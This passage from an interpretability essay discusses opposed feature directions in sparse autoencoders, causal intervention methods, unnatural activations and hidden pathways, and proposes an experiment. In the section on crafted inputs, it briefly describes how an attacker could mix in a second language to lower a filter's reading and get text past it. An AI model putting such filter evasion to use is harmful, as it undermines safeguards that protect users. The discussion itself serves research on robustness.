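Because these directions were rough estimates, Bal lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and one had a matched entry that never activated. The median steering ratio was 2.2, compared with about 38 in the better toy autoencoder. One such entry in seven matches is too few to estimate a rate, and the test didn't show that it came from an antipodal pair. A single entry was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with a positive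 sign for some and a negative sign for others. Bal notes that rough direction estimates could also produce this pattern.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), another study of language models, classifies dictionary entries by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output. These two roles can belong to different entries, whereas for Bal's antipodal pairs they depend on the sign of a single entry.

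An axis can also have two entries that point in opposite directions, as in the pairs that Sun and colleagues found. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best nonnegative autoencoder gives a variable one entry if the variable is zero more than half of the time, and two opposite entries otherwise. This theory explains the pairs as two halves of one variable, without reference to mutually exclusive properties.

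When two entries represent an axis, zeroing one removes only half of it. Similarly, *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that when several entries share a feature, ablating one leaves the others intact and makes the feature look less important than it is. The paper recommends steering in both directions instead, which shows what lies at each end of the axis. The two ends sometimes have seemingly unrelated effects. For example, steering some narrative-related features negatively produced the model's usual assistant persona.

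Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B in both directions along opposed pairs. They had the model continue a passage with and without steering, and used another language model to judge which end of the axis the continuation matched. For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the continuation toward the topic that the chosen entry had tracked in that passage. For the best pairs, the judge rated only 2–5% of cases unclear. When it compared the continuations with examples from other passages, it rated 53–80% unclear, which suggests that the axis's meaning depends on the context.

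These results fit the idea that the model uses the axis to track which of two topics is active. But pushing the activation toward one topic also pushes it away from the other, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changed the continuation. Varying the size of the push would help distinguish them. If the continuation loses the first topic when the activation reaches zero but gains the second only beyond zero, the two ends of the axis have separate effects.

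Sun and colleagues removed an entire axis, including both opposed directions, near the end of the model, and the model's predictions became less spread out over possible next words. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling factor in the layer's normalisation step. This axis seems to help control how confident the model is, so its two ends are probably higher and lower values of one quantity rather than two competing properties.

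### Separate subspaces for separate variables

To test a causal graph, a researcher needs to find its variables in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to do this. The method assigns each variable its own *subspace*, a set of directions perpendicular to those of every other variable.

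The method rotates the activation vector and divides the rotated coordinates into groups, one for each variable. To change a variable, it copies that variable's coordinates from a run on another input, rotates the vector back and lets the network continue. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the causal graph's predictions as often as possible.

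A rotation can separate features that share neurons. In one of the paper's examples, a two-neuron layer mixes two true-or-false inputs by rotating them by 20°, and the method rotates them back. But that layer has one dimension for each input, while the two features in an antipodal pair share one dimension.

Suppose the French direction is w, the German direction is −w, and the method has to assign one subspace to each language. If w lies entirely in the first subspace, then copying that subspace from another text changes both languages at once, and copying the second changes neither. The search could instead split w between the two subspaces. If a share a of its squared length lies in the first, copying that subspace gives

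new h = a × (h from the other text) + (1 − a) × (h from the original text)

With an equal split, copying "French" from a French text (h = 1) into a German one (h = −1) gives h = 0, which reads as neither language, whereas a graph with separate French and German variables predicts both. Changing the split, a, doesn't help because both readouts still depend on the single number h. A graph with one merged variable avoids the problem because that variable can be assigned the whole axis.

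*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs. The subspaces remain perpendicular, so the extension doesn't help with an antipodal pair. If the search fails to separate two opposed features, this shows only that they share an axis, not whether the opposition encodes exclusivity or just saves space.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) changes the definition of a joint intervention. Most frameworks treat setting several variables at once as a combination of separate settings. In Englberger and Dhami's example, three concepts have directions in a two-dimensional space, so the separate settings have three degrees of freedom but the activations have only two. Their framework doesn't require the two to match. For an antipodal pair, it would allow every pair of settings (x₁, x₂) to correspond to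 the single number x₁ − x₂. This accurately describes the loss of information but doesn't recover the joint state.

The search can work in the next layer, where the neurons N₁ = ReLU(h) and N₂ = ReLU(−h) each have their own dimension. But combining the value of N₁ from a French text with the value of N₂ from a German one, as in the earlier example, puts the network in a state that no text produces.

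### Activations that no input produces

Many other interventions have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing coordinates from different inputs eventually produces activations outside the natural range, unless the natural activations form a box aligned with the coordinate axes. At least one of N₁ and N₂ is always zero, so their natural values form an L shape, and the mixed state (1, 1) lies outside it.

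Grant and colleagues argue that moving activations outside their natural range can be harmless. If later layers ignore a change, it can't affect conclusions about the output. They also describe two values that never occur together naturally but can be combined safely, because later layers use only the sign of one of them and the intervention doesn't change that sign.

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which natural examples of class A activate one of two hidden neurons. When they added the average difference between classes A and B to a class-B example, the network classified the result as A, but it did so because of a third neuron that is inactive for every natural example. They call this a *hidden pathway*.

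An antipodal pair could easily feed into a neuron that no text activates. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(N₁ + N₂ − 1.2), and neither N₁ nor N₂ ever exceeds 1. If no text activates this neuron, training hardly affects its outgoing weights. Forcing both N₁ and N₂ to 1 gives it a value of 0.8, and its effect on the output may then reflect little more than its random initial weights. Yet the same forced state can also reveal real connections, as in the earlier example of a neuron that German activity suppresses. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the final output alone, so they have to trace which neurons produced it.

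Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways. They added artificial pathways to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The models' tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The added pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had depended on them.

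On the pronoun task, standard measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen's method instead keeps each later neuron within the values it takes when ordinary prompts lead to the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer then shrinks sharply, the intervention probably relied on unnatural activity. The method worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

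That second case applies to opposed features, because N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 1 are each ordinary values. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in unmodified models relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. But the same check caught no more than 2.6% of the successful interventions that worked through planted pathways using unnatural combinations, so it provides very little evidence about forced joint states.

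Distributed alignment search also tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. A high success rate for a two-variable graph can therefore be misleading if the search could use activations that the model never produces.

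### Crafted inputs and constraints learned from data

People can also produce unusual states through a network's inputs alone. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that crafted inputs can exploit overlapping feature directions by activating combinations of features that never occur in natural data. Correlations in the training data helped determine which directions overlapped, and so which attacks worked. When their toy networks had enough dimensions to keep the directions perpendicular, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

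The researchers didn't test mutually exclusive features specifically. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, a crafted input can't make both readouts positive, but it can use one feature to hide the other. Suppose a filter blocks text when its French reading is high. An attacker could add enough German to a French text to lower that reading from 1 to 0.1. If no training text mixed the two languages, this error would never have increased the training loss, so nothing in training would have pushed the network to avoid it.

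A constraint learned from data might describe the network's readings of the two features or the input itself. The geometry of the feature directions prevents both readings from being positive, whatever the input. But a low French reading means that the text contains little French only while inputs resemble the training data. A causal graph should therefore apply the constraint to the readings, not to the input variables.

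*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) suggests that training on inputs altered to increase a network's error does not discourage opposed directions. Elimadi trained networks to compress 100 independent features into 20 dimensions. Some trained normally, while for others half of the loss came from the altered inputs. TheLatter group dropped more features, and the features it kept tended to have a total interference close to −1, which Elimadi interprets as antipodal, meaning that they form pairs pointing in opposite directions.

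If that interpretation is right, training for robustness can favour opposed directions even when the features aren't mutually exclusive, which supports the compression account. However, a total of −1 could also come from several weaker overlaps. Elimadi doesn't explain why robust training would favour antipodal pairs. One possible reason is that, in such a pair, a disturbance to one feature spreads only to the other.

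In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and robust training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This is unsurprising, because a weak feature had one thirtieth the strength of a strong one and so contributed about 900 times less to the squared error. Neither experiment included mutually exclusive features, so the study doesn't test whether opposition encodes exclusivity, but it does show that an experiment on exclusivity has to keep the features equally strong.

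### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study described so far varies exclusivity, rarity and capacity separately and then tests the joint state. Small networks would be enough for a first version. It could use 20 features of equal strength, arranged in ten designated pairs:

- **Exclusivity.** The two features in a pair occur together never, half as often as chance, or exactly as often as chance.
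- **Rarity.** Each feature is present in 2%, 10% or 30% of inputs, whatever the level of exclusivity.
- **Capacity.** The hidden layer has 10, 15, 20 or 30 dimensions, so some networks have to share dimensions and others have room to spare.

The experiment needs two tasks because reconstruction alone does little to push exclusive features from 90° to 180° apart. In the first task, the network reconstructs clean inputs. In the second, it receives noisy evidence for both features and reports which are present. If the features are exclusive, evidence for one should count against the other. Three levels of exclusivity, three of rarity, four widths and two tasks make 72 settings. Training ten networks for each setting would mean 720 in total, which is feasible because networks of this size train quickly.

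After training, the researcher would give the network an input in the joint state, where both features are at full strength. Networks trained on exclusive pairs would not have received such an input before. The researcher would then force the joint state by overwriting the later neurons that read the two features, first with small values and then with full ones. Each time, the researcher would record the hidden activation, both readouts, the final output and any neuron that natural inputs never activate. For comparison, the researcher would also force two features from different pairs.

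The last step is the rewiring test described earlier, which gives the two features perpendicular directions. If a later connection still makes one feature suppress the other, the exclusion doesn't depend on the opposed directions.

| Measurement | If opposition only saves space | If the network uses it to represent exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between exclusive features in wide layers | Similar in both tasks | Closer to 180° in the noisy task |
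| Effect of rarity at a fixed level of exclusivity | Rarer pairs are more often opposed in narrow layers | Exclusive pairs stay opposed in wide layers even when common |
| Joint input in wide layers | Both features appear in the output | Each feature weakens the other |
| Accuracy on noisy inputs after rewiring | Stays the same or improves | Falls |

The results could be mixed. For example, mutually exclusive features might be opposed only in narrow layers, but rewiring might still reduce accuracy there. That would mean the opposition began as a way to save space and later layers came to rely on it.

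A larger version could train two language models on the same multilingual text, except that one model's bilingual documents would be replaced with separate French and German texts of similar length and subject, so that both models saw each language equally often. Some mixture would remain, because French texts quote German words, but the models would differ mainly in how often the languages occur together. Researchers could then test both models on bilingual contracts, which would provide a natural joint state without overwriting activations.
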